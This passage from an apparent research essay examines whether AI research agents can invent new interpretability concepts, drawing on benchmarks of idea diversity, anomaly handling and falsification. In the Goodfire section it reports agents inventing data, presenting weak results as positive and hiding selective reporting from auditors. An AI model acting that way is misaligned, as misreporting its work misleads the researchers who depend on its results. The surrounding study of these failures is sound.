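The score is 1 if all seven kinds of idea are equally common and 0 if every idea is of the same kind. If half the ideas were of one kind and the rest were spread evenly over the other six, it would be 0.82. The human ideas scored 0.93, and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

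The prompt may explain part of this difference, because asking the models to find gaps across the papers encouraged them to make connections. The individual ideas were often good. Based on the labels a model assigned to the ideas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified a precise difficulty about as well as the humans did.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that novelty scores rate one idea at a time, so they can't detect this kind of narrowness. Running more copies of a model doesn't remove it. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ideas from independent sessions with a model tend to vary less than those from independent people. Anthropic's nine alignment agents had the same problem.

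A preference for connecting ideas isn't necessarily bad for inventing units, since sparse autoencoders connected neuroscience with the study of language models. A reluctance to contradict would be worse. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to judge ideas that 26 models and systems had derived from their own papers. The AI ideas rarely departed from the original work or denied part of it. People who adopted directions as units had to deny most of the field's assumption that the neuron is the natural part to study.

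### How much do people repeat?

*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides a rough human baseline. It compares 1,136 human papers from 2026, and equally large sets of AI proposals, with earlier literature. Of the human papers, 37% shared their motivation with an earlier paper and 19% their problem, but only 3.4% shared their approach and 3.0% their research plan.

Every set of AI proposals overlapped less than the human papers did, which, taken at face value, would make people less original than AI. The difference was greatest for approaches and plans, which the human papers repeated many times more often.

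*IdeaTaste* warns against reading the figures this way, because some of the human papers continue a research group's own earlier projects. Such papers normally cite that earlier work, whereas the documents that Gupta and Pruthi examined did not name their sources. The comparison therefore measures repetition in general and provides little evidence about repetition without citation.

A better baseline would be easy to set up, because the 2024 study produced 49 human proposals in the same format and style as the AI ones. Experts could review a mix of both, told to assume that each one is copied. If they also found sources for a quarter of the human proposals, the 24% rate would reflect research proposals in general more than AI.

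### What people added when they borrowed

Interpretability's own units would do badly in a hunt for sources. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe small patches of photographs as sums of a few learned patterns, *φ*, each with a strength *a*. Their method, called sparse coding, makes this quantity small:

loss = ‖patch − (a₁φ₁ + … + aₘφₘ)‖² + λ(S(a₁) + … + S(aₘ))

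*S* penalizes strengths other than zero, and one option they considered for it was the size of *a*. If we choose that option, replace the patch with a layer's activations, allow only positive strengths and add a constant, we get the SAE loss that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023.

Work on word vectors was even closer. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and others described the vector of an ambiguous word, such as "tie", as a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, and used sparse coding to recover the senses. The idea that several meanings share one vector and a method for separating them were therefore in print four years before *Zoom In*. On the scale that Gupta and Pruthi gave their experts, SAEs might well score 4.

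One difference is that Bricken and colleagues said where their method came from. They also added a good deal to it. Olshausen and Field had asked what kind of code suits natural images, and the patterns they found resembled the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Bricken and colleagues asked which parts a trained network uses. An experiment can contradict an answer to that question, and they tested theirs by removing features. They also used a trained encoder to replace the slow search for how strongly each pattern appears in an image patch.

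The idea of directions changed in a similar way. Researchers had already found directions in word vectors, and Olah and colleagues added an explanation, now disputed, of why a single neuron responds to both cats and cars.

The resonance proposal added much less. It kept Lin and colleagues' question, renamed most of their steps, and explained nothing that they had left unexplained. Adding so little is a better reason to mark it down than borrowing, since the standard for a unit change doesn't depend on whether the unit derives from earlier ones. The same reason would apply if a person had written the proposal.

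Hidden borrowing still counts against an agent in practice, because readers can't tell what an idea adds until they find the work it started from. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models to include citations, the models mostly named a few well-known papers. An agent that proposes a unit could instead have to submit the closest known source and a step-by-step comparison like the one above. Models already seem fairly good at the comparison once they have the right paper, so most of the effort would go into finding it.

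## Do research agents follow up anomalies or explain them away?

A new unit has to explain an anomaly, so an agent that never pursues odd results is unlikely to propose a new unit, even if its ideas look original. Most of the unit changes in this history began when someone took an odd result seriously, though transcoders are the main exception. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how agents treat anomalous results, mostly outside interpretability.

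### Seven responses to an odd result

*The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) sorts people's responses to anomalous data into seven kinds, using cases from the history of science and from classrooms. Each kind has a counterpart in interpretability.

| Response | Interpretability example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Claude Opus 5 submits a feature for Portuguese that its own test showed responding more strongly to English |
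| Reject the data | Cammarata distrusts the generated images that made the cat-and-car neuron look as if it had no single meaning |
| Exclude the data from the theory | A researcher says that dictionaries of directions were never meant to cover the days of the week, which lie on a circle |
| Set the data aside for later | Ameisen and colleagues add error terms to their graphs for whatever their latents don't explain |
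| Reinterpret the data | Mechanist finds that a job done by three attention heads in one model takes 25 in another, and calls the job "more distributed" |
| Adjust the theory | Designers nest an SAE's dictionary to reduce absorption, but keep the direction as the unit |
| Change the theory | Engels and others accept the circle and allow features to have more than one dimension |

Only the last response can produce a new unit, but the others are often correct. For example, Cammarata may well be right about the images.

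### What Goodfire saw in 2025

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, from October 2025, describes several months of work with agents, including Scribe, which runs experiments. In an early trial, the researchers gave Scribe the genomics model Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to "find interesting SAE features". One feature it picked, number 2812, responds to DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery cells use to build proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this feature in their paper on Evo 2. Scribe therefore found a feature worth publishing with very little direction, although it was choosing from a dictionary of features that people had supplied.

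Goodfire also lists three common faults. Agents take shortcuts, such as plotting invented data that follow the expected trend when they can't download the real data. They present weak results as positive, for instance by calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal" or by highlighting the one input in a hundred that worked. They mistake bugs for breakthroughs, accepting 100% accuracy that a more sceptical researcher would attribute to a coding error.

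Inventing data and describing results too positively both hide anomalies. In the SAE project, Claude mistook a bug for proof that an idea had failed, which is the opposite of mistaking a bug for a breakthrough. In both cases, the agent interpreted a number before checking the code that produced it.

Goodfire doesn't say how often these faults occurred, and it was describing 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4. It expected many of the faults to fade as models improved, and in the meantime it had a second agent criticise the first one's work.

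### Tests that can only agree

An agent can also avoid anomalies by running only experiments that it expects to confirm its idea. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this habit in people in 1960. He showed them the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. People tend to guess "even numbers rising by two" and try something like 8, 10, 12. But the real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so 8, 10, 12 fits both rules and can't expose the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose it, because that triple fits the real rule but not the guess.

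An agent that labels features can make the same mistake. Suppose a feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", but the agent labels it "so far". If the agent then tests the label only on texts containing "so far", it will never discover that the label is too narrow.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven language models similar number puzzles, with up to 45 turns for each. Success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B, a small model answering without extended reasoning, to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tried to disprove their own guesses usually did better. The study also tested prompts borrowed from studies of people, such as an instruction to try a triple opposite to the last one in some respect. Among the models that reason at length before answering, these prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%.

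*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used categories instead of numbers. For example, a model might see three vertebrates and have to discover that the rule is "animals". GPT-5.2-Chat scored highest of the twelve models, at 75%, while the best model without extended reasoning scored 41%. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were ones it expected to confirm its guess, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning.

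These games make confirming tests look worse than they generally are. The designers chose examples that would make the first guess too narrow, which is when a confirming test is useless. A test expected to confirm a guess can refute it if the guess is too broad.

### Rooms with altered physics

Players of Wason's puzzle know that there is a rule to find, and so do models in most tests set in simulated physics, such as *DiscoverPhysics* (2026). In real research, nobody tells the researcher that there is an anomaly. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore told models only to explore freely and report what they learned. The models explored 15 simulated rooms of balls and boxes, 14 of which had one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly. They could push and throw things and build their own instruments,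 for up to 100 turns. A discovery counted only if the report stated the law correctly, including when it applied, and the experiments supported every claim.

GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs in the altered rooms, or 16.7%. The other eleven models made none.

In one room, a steady force drives a red ball north, and any push or throw pauses the force for a while. While holding a blue ball, Astra saw the red one start to move. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but ignored it and carried on with its plan.

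Astra could also distinguish between two explanations of the same result. In another room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, either because they swapped colours or because each flipped to the other colour. Astra then collided two red balls, which should both stay red if balls swap colours and both turn blue if they flip. Both stayed red, which fits swapping.

A model can score zero and still notice something. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law in 16.7% of runs but never had adequate evidence for all its claims. Astra's reports were nearly always well supported but usually incomplete. In one, it found that red balls attract each other but not how the force depends on distance. When the researchers told Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its success rate rose only to 28.6%, so it usually failed even when it knew there was something to find. Yang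 and colleagues didn't test people, and a person told to explore freely might also ignore a ball that moves by itself.

The models also made the opposite error. In the room with ordinary physics, another model acting as judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming a false anomaly or explaining ordinary events without enough support. None of the 13 came from Astra.

### When someone hands over the anomaly

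*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents anomalies to explain, so they don't have to notice them first. Each of its 26 problems, from fields such as neuroscience and plasma physics, begins with observations that challenge current understanding. An agent gets up to four hours to run experiments and explain the observations. Experts wrote 306 questions that a perfect explanation would answer.

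| | Predictive accuracy | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |

The best agents predicted new measurements almost as well as the human explanations did, but their explanations accounted for much less. The gap probably overstates the human advantage, because the research behind the human answers had no four-hour limit and some of the questions draw on it. Newer models answered more questions than older ones from the same company, and the gain was much larger for Claude.

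The logs contain a clear case of an agent setting an anomaly aside. While studying a simulated worm's nervous system, Claude Fable 5.1 recorded as "Surprise 1" that the network either responded gradually or fired all at once, with little in between. It listed the threshold between the two as a useful follow-up, then chose input strengths that kept the responses gradual. In a fusion problem, it suspected that one result was an artefact of the simulation but didn't run the test that would have shown whether it was. But agents sometimes dropped explanations that the evidence contradicted.

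Agents may also fail to recognise a good explanation they already have. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that models generate better laws than they can reliably select.

### Changing their minds

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, searched agents' logs for changes of belief. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and had Claude label each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on. In 68% of logs, the agent gathered evidence and went on without using it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and it revised a belief in response to a refuting result in only 26%.

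The 71% is not a failure rate, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and some of the tasks only involved carrying out a known procedure. The figure for unused evidence is harder to excuse, since it was still 60% in the tasks that depended on testing hypotheses. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolding, the software that prompts a model and runs its tools, can't fix this. Of the variation in success that they could account for, the choice of scaffold explained only 1.5%, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But they compared two general-purpose scaffolds, neither built to make agents revise beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a scaffold built for that purpose, which makes the agent write down how likely it thinks each hypothesis is and revisit the estimate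 after each test. The agent stated and updated beliefs only with this support, and even then the evidence didn't overturn the hypotheses it had rated likely at the start. Either those hypotheses deserved their ratings or the agent didn't test them hard enough. Together with the prompts that helped in Wason's puzzle, these results suggest that some of the weakness is a habit that instructions can change.

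Agents can also accept false results too readily. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive projects that sometimes returned a plausible but false result. An agent was counted as catching the false result if it immediately asked to repeat the study. When 2025 models such as GPT-5 and o3 judged the false results in isolation, many did no better than guessing, at about 50%, and their catch rate within a project could be even lower. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because an agent in a project can also move on or draw a conclusion, so guessing wouldn't catch half. The agents asked to repeat false results much more often than true ones, which shows some ability to tell them apart, but they still mostly accepted the false results.

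### People shelve anomalies too

In 1980 Luis Alvarez and others reported unusually high levels of iridium in rock from when the dinosaurs died out, and took it as evidence of a meteor or comet. Chinn and Brewer describe a later conference on mass extinctions at which nobody mentioned iridium, even though Alvarez was there. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's laws, and assumed someone would eventually find an explanation within those laws. In one chemistry class, 45% of students whose correct measurements contradicted their beliefs said the measurements were wrong. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn describe a mixed record among famous scientists, some of whom made a habit of pursuing surprises.

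The closest comparison between people and models is on Wason's puzzle. Only 6 of his 29 participants guessed the rule on their first try, but 21 (72%) eventually found it, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73% on a different set of rules. The other studies didn't give people the same task under the same conditions, so they can't show that agents are worse than people at following up anomalies.

### Why agents move on

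One difference is that a person can remember a shelved anomaly and come back to it, as Cammarata did with the cat-and-car neuron. Goodfire called its agents' lack of long-term memory a crucial limitation. An agent that starts each project afresh will lose "Surprise 1" unless someone saves the log and gives it to a later agent.

Training probably matters as well. Developers often train agents on tasks with a definite end, where a detour uses up steps and earns no reward unless it helps finish the task. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found some evidence for this by planting complete solutions where agents would see them. In 97.5% of its attempts at one set of everyday computer tasks, GPT-OSS-120B read a help page saying that a certain command would return the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5%. The researchers then trained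 another model either on these everyday tasks alone or on a broader set. The version trained on the everyday tasks alone finished more of them at the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but it used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%) and solved slightly fewer tasks when it had ten attempts at each.

The experiment can't distinguish a lack of curiosity from a reluctance to cheat, because running a command that returns the answer looks like cheating. On a different set of tasks, letting GPT-OSS-120B reason for longer raised its use of planted solutions from 11% to 37%.

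Developers also train models on ratings of their answers, and a rater who sees only a finished report will probably prefer a clear success to a list of loose ends. That preference would encourage the positive spin that Goodfire saw. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that auditors were much worse at detecting problems such as selective reporting when they saw only an AI scientist's paper than when they also had its logs and code.

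### The price of chasing everything

Moving on is also usually right, because most anomalies are bugs or noise. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who wrote that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great discovery out of hand "will be right 95% of the time".

Suppose an agent finds 100 anomalies, only one of them real. Chanin found that properly testing one change to an SAE can cost more than $1,000, so assume that each full investigation costs $1,000. Investigating all 100 would cost $100,000 and turn up one real anomaly. An agent that dismisses them all spends nothing and is right 99% of the time, so a score based on accuracy would favour it.

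A cheap first check changes the sums. Suppose that for $10 the agent can rerun the experiment with a new random seed and confirm that the code did what it was supposed to do. Suppose also that this removes 90% of the false anomalies and keeps 90% of the real ones. On average, 9.9 false anomalies and 0.9 real ones remain, and the total cost is

100 × $10 + 10.8 × $1,000 = $11,800

| Policy | Cost | Real anomalies found | Cost per real anomaly |
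|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss all 100 | $0 | 0 | none found |
| Investigate all 100 | $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| Check first, then investigate | $11,800 | 0.9 | about $13,100 |

All of these numbers except the $1,000 are invented. The check also saves people's time, which Goodfire describes as the main bottleneck, by leaving them about 11 investigations to review instead of 100. Even so, about 10 of those 11 would come to nothing, and a real anomaly may lead only to a better method.

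The kind of check matters more than how much effort it takes. An agent can rerun an experiment without relying on its current unit of analysis, but to judge whether a result makes sense, it has to compare the result with what it would expect under that unit. Judging results this way would filter out the anomalies that call for a new unit.

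## What are the arguments that language models can or cannot change the framework?

If agents neglect anomalies partly out of habit, better prompts or training may fix that. Some people think the obstacle comes from something more basic, the way developers build language models, and would remain even if an agent investigated every anomaly. Others think agents already have the abilities needed to invent a concept.

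### Training on what people already believe

In 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a well-known case against the idea that language models can change the framework. *The Einstein AI model* describes how he was a straight-A student who could predict what examiners wanted, but became an average researcher. On this view, breakthroughs come from people who reject what everyone has learned, as Copernicus did when he put the Sun at the centre. A language model learns to predict what people have written, so it will tend to repeat what they believe. Fortune (2025) reports Wolf's point that a discovery is usually the most interesting output rather than the most likely one. By this argument, a model that had read mostly about neurons would keep dividing networks into neurons.

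*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) gives an extreme example of a model using old concepts to explain new things. The model, which writes only Classical Chinese, explained "the internet" in the language of Qing-dynasty manufacturing quotas and "artificial intelligence" through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma. But it was given only the terms, and a scholar from 1800 would also have had to guess what they meant. The example therefore doesn't test whether a model can form a concept from evidence.

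Wolf's argument is weakest where it moves from "likely text" to "majority opinion". A model predicts what comes next from everything before it, so after several pages of results that neurons can't explain, a likely next paragraph might well propose giving up neurons as the unit of analysis. The training text also contains minority views. Aristarchus put the Sun at the centre about 1,800 years before Copernicus, and directions were described in print long before interpretability researchers adopted them. A model could therefore change the framework by developing a neglected idea. Developers also train models further by rewarding them for solving problems, which makes their output depend less on what people usually write.

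Wolf wrote that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. The proofs of 2026 have made that claim out of date, although VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Wolf had expected elegant proofs and said in advance that they wouldn't count, because the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing a game as good as Go. Another of Wolf's examples sets a lower standard. Biologists knew CRISPR as a bacterial immune system until Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Agents already find new uses for known mechanisms, as Claude did with a 2010 paper on sparse coding.

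### A leap that the data can't supply

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) makes the stronger claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of this kind of invention. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, uses general relativity as a case study. Einstein couldn't have deduced its axioms, because axioms are where deduction starts. He couldn't have generalised from data either, because the only known anomaly in Newton's theory of gravity was Mercury's orbit. That leaves abduction, which means guessing at a cause that would explain something surprising. Einstein made his guesses by imagining physical situations, and Zahavy argues that a model will need a realistic simulation of the physical world to do the same.

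The case study shows that abduction matters, but it doesn't show that language models can't do it. GPT-6 Astra did this on a small scale when it explained the ball that moved by itself. Interpretability researchers also have far more data than Einstein had. An agent can run a network on any input and change any weight, so it can get much further by generalising from results. And physical intuition seems an unlikely source of ideas about spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

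### Guess often and keep the best

The main argument that language models can change the framework is that a conceptual leap consists of recombination and selection. Someone combines existing ideas and keeps the few results that work. Several of interpretability's units of analysis came from other fields this way, and agents can try combinations much faster than people can.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) puts some of this into mathematics, building on a statistical rule from 1953 called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose 1,000 training documents each state one fact, and 200 of those facts appear only once. The rule estimates that 20% of new documents would state a fact missing from the first 1,000. A well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur, will then make statements absent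 from its training data about 20% of the time.

Some of these unseen statements are wild errors. Others are plausible conjectures, and a few of those are true. Let μ be the number of once-seen facts divided by the number of documents, ρ the share of unseen statements that are wild, and γ the share of conjectures that are true. Ignoring errors in calibration and sampling,

share of output that is a discovery ≈ μ × (1 − ρ) × γ

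If μ is 0.2, ρ is 0.5 and γ is 0.1, then 1% of the output is discoveries, 9% is plausible but false, and 10% is wild. On this account, a model that makes discoveries must also make things up. Earlier work had treated once-seen facts only as a cause of false statements, but Uzunoglu and colleagues also treat them as a source of discoveries.

Experiments tested the idea by training models on datasets with different shares of facts that appeared only once. Models that had seen more of these facts produced more correct chemical formulas and DNA changes that were absent from their training data. Each of these is a new instance of a familiar kind, like a new beetle species, so the experiments support the idea that recombination can produce new instances but don't show whether it can produce new kinds. The theory also assumes a fixed list of possible statements. That list could include "Treat a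 word tied to a role as the unit", but we can't determine from the theory whether existing text would make this statement look like a conjecture worth testing or like noise.

Selecting the right conjecture is harder than generating plausible ones. Given the numbers above, someone has to pick the one true conjecture out of ten plausible ones, and nobody has an automatic way to check new units of analysis.

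### Work that nobody can grade quickly

That gap is the basis of another argument that agents cannot change the framework. Developers improve models fastest on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Conceptual work has no such automatic check, so training should improve it least.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When their project had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A more specific result may be more useful, since reviewers also reject many human papers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report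 in *MIT Technology Review*. Designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure and how, which is a large part of inventing a unit.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers what this means for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He proposes automating a great deal of that first and using it to help automate the rest, which he calls "conceptual alignment research". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that human judgement on some tasks is wrong in consistent ways as well as noisy. Agents could therefore produce convincing work full of errors that nobody notices, which would be worse than slow progress. Interpretability researchers have already faced a similar concern, because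 SAEs can find convincing features in untrained networks.

Carlsmith also gives the best reply. Responding to a reader, Carlsmith agreed that companies will want AI that is good at conceptual thinking, because ordinary sciences require it, and added that experiments in these sciences give plenty of feedback. People also have a better record of judging work in biology or physics than in philosophy. Inventing a unit of analysis seems to belong with biology and physics. It takes conceptual thinking, but researchers can experiment on the network, and a bad unit eventually leads to bad predictions.

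Supporters of agents can also point to how fast research skill is rising. On METR's original measure, the length of tasks that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months, and TasteVal found that their efficiency at choosing experiments doubles even faster. Some of this progress may carry over to work that is harder to check. For example, newer Claude models explained EurekaBench's anomalies much better than older ones. But most of these tests supply the measurements and success criteria, so the trend is weak evidence that agents can replace them.

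### Grading a unit by what it does

If nobody can grade a new unit directly, researchers may be able to judge it by its effects. A good unit should let them predict what a network will do, describe the network more briefly, or steer it more precisely than before, and a computer can score all three.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how such a score can go wrong. Physicists often try to replace a complicated system with a few variables that predict their own future. A description that assigns the number 0 to every state always correctly predicts that the next state will also be assigned 0. No description could be shorter, but this one contains no information about the system. It still passed a standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and it failed on the other five only because of a numerical problem.

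An interpretability score has the same loophole. Removing a single neuron usually changes a large model's output very little, so always predicting no change would be roughly right in most such experiments.

The remedy was to also test whether the description preserves quantities that someone chose in advance. This test rejected the empty description on all 129 systems. On a set of artificial systems with known answers, the two tests together accepted all 24 correct descriptions and rejected all 72 sham ones. But someone has to choose the quantities, and that choice is part of a framework. For a language model, the obvious choice is the model's output, which can be chosen without assuming that the units are neurons or directions.

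A labelling method can reject shams and still do poorly on other tests. One method in the same paper labelled each SAE feature with the next word it was most associated with, and it correctly rejected all 16 sham features. If a label is right, removing the feature should hurt the model's predictions of that word more than its other predictions. This happened for only 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% for similarly active features with other labels. The test could have missed some correct labels, but in the smaller of the two models, where the researchers could check this, it detected 90% of the directions they had built to affect a particular word. Indirect grading can therefore work if graders try it on both shams and cases with known answers.

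An agent scored on immediate gains in prediction would reject some good concepts at first. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* looks at eight episodes in which particle physicists introduced a concept, and finds that no measurement prompted the concept in four of them. For instance, theorists proposed the charm quark to cancel certain unwanted terms in their equations, and experimenters found it later. Such an agent would have dropped the idea.

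### Cut-off tests

A cut-off test could settle more than these arguments do. Developers train a model only on text from before a discovery, give it the evidence people had at the time, and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a system trained on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026) reports another version, in which the system gets scientific knowledge from before 1901 and has to derive Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. Wolf, who is much more doubtful about AI, suggested the same kind of test.

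A training cutoff of 1911 makes the task easier, because the training data could include the starting point of general relativity. Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region in 1907.

Without a cut-off, it is hard to tell discovery from memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gave a language model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival theories and asked which one reinterpreted the existing description. The model was right 87% of the time when the names were visible, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised them. Memory may explain some of this drop, but the biggest drop, from 83% to 25%, was on two episodes that the researchers had made up, which the model can't have memorised. Readable names probably help a model to understand a problem as well as to remember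 the answer.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it examples of programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. The best answer was a real but very small generalisation. Given a function that shifts letters five places forward, the model wrote one that shifts them back by changing a plus to a minus.

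*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* comes closer to Hassabis's test. Its developers trained the model on text from before 1900, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about observations that its physics can't explain, such as radioactive decay. One checkpoint scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and a later one did better. But the task states that the model's physics fails, which physicists in 1900 had to work out for themselves.

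Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Despite a filter, talkie had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to rate its answers in training, and a smaller version ended up writing in listicles. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 dated events, measuring how unlikely each event is according to a model and whether the model can recall it. Events begin to become less likely under the model around the cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) found that this change was gradual and started before the official cut-off, because the court chronicles that dominate its later material stop in 1820, and officials compiled the next set in 1856. People write up a period after it ends, so a model has the least information about the years just before its cut-off.

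The more serious limit is the amount of old text. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If such a model failed to derive relativity, we would learn little about the models that now prove theorems.

### The same test for polysemantic neurons

Interpretability has an advantage here because its literature is small. Developers could remove interpretability text written after 2021, keep nearly everything else, and train a model about as strong as today's best. They would then give the model a network and tools for changing activations and weights, show it some polysemantic neurons, and ask it to explain them.

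The test first needs an earlier cut-off date, because *Zoom In* proposed superposition in March 2020. A model with a 2021 cut-off could have read about it in its training data, although it would have seen few discussions of it. A 2021 cut-off could still test whether a model would invent sparse features or something better. To test for directions and superposition, the cut-off would have to be no later than November 2017, when Olah and colleagues first described the cat-and-car neuron. Word vectors and sparse coding would remain in the training data, which is fair because people had them too.

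Leaks would be harder to find than talkie's knowledge of the United Nations. An event has a date and a name, but the idea that many features share a few neurons can turn up in a neuroscience paper, a code library or a conversation written by an AI that had read *Zoom In*. Developers could search for such text and test how well the model predicts the text of later interpretability papers, compared with papers on unrelated subjects from the same years. They could never be certain that they had removed every leak, so if the model succeeded, someone would need to read its notes closely to see how it reached its result.

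The prompt can also give away too much. "Polysemantic" already implies that a neuron has several meanings, which is part of what the model is supposed to find. Even a neutral description would single out the odd neurons. A better test would give the model the whole network and a practical task, such as predicting the effects of removing parts, and leave it to discover that some neurons don't fit. Providing a function that returns activations along any chosen direction would also suggest the answer.

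A failure would also need careful interpretation. Olah and colleagues took years to arrive at superposition, and many other capable researchers never did. A few failed runs would show only that a model isn't reliably better than these researchers were.

Finally, treating superposition as the only right answer would repeat the problem with answer keys for toy models. A model that agreed with Cammarata about the cat-and-car neuron would fail under a 2022 answer key, even though its answer might be closer to the truth. Graders could instead score each account on its predictions and require it to outperform other accounts, including one that predicts "nothing will happen".

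## What happens when people propose units and agents test them?

Researchers can use agents to study units of analysis without knowing whether agents could invent one. A person defines a candidate unit and says in advance what result would count against it, and agents run the tests on many models, layers and random starts. Tigges and colleagues did roughly this when they had agents help test neurons for three ways they could fail as units of analysis. Given only the agents' descriptions, a model could write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token corpus.

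### A favourite that lost

Parameter decomposition splits a network into small pieces but doesn't determine which ones belong to the same mechanism. To find a way to group them, Mayner compared ten measures of how similar two pieces are. The plan for the comparison was unusually clear about what would count as failure.

Coactivation treats two pieces as similar if they matter on the same inputs, while Fisher cosine treats them as similar if small changes to them would shift the network's output in the same direction. Suppose one piece makes "Paris" more likely after a mention of the Eiffel Tower, and another does so after a mention of the French government. Fisher cosine would tend to group them, while coactivation would tend to keep them apart.

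Before the main test, Mayner named Fisher cosine as the favourite and wrote that it would be refuted if coactivation recovered the known mechanisms and Fisher cosine did not. Committing in advance matters when there are ten candidates. If each had an independent 5% chance of looking good by luck, there would be about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one did, and someone who chose a favourite afterwards would probably choose that one.

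The test used 20 published decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms. Fifteen came from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues and five from its successor, VPD. Mayner scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts the pairs of pieces that are together in both the proposed grouping and the true one. When both groupings have groups of the same sizes, it is

ARI = (matching pairs − matches expected by chance) / (total true pairs − matches expected by chance)

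For example, six pieces might form three mechanisms of two pieces each. If a measure pairs the pieces of one mechanism correctly but mixes up the other two, it gets one of three pairs right. There are 15 possible pairs and 3 are true, so a random grouping would get 3 × 3/15, or 0.6, right on average. The score is scaled so that random groupings average 0 and a perfect grouping scores 1, which gives this measure (1 − 0.6)/(3 − 0.6), or 0.17.

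| Similarity measure | ARI on the published networks | ARI on planted mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous coactivation | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Full K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.36 |

On the published networks, Fisher cosine did worse than coactivation every time and no better than a control with shuffled data. K-FAC, a related measure that also accounts for each piece's inputs, did somewhat better.

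The last column comes from 27 artificial decompositions that Mayner built with a known grouping, and Fisher cosine came out ahead on them. Mayner didn't count this as a win because the plan also required the baseline, coactivation, to rate two pieces from the same mechanism as more similar than two pieces from different mechanisms at least 60% of the time. Coactivation did so more than 99% of the time on the published networks, but a version of it did so only 47% of the time on the artificial ones. That is worse than guessing, so beating it is weak evidence for Fisher cosine.

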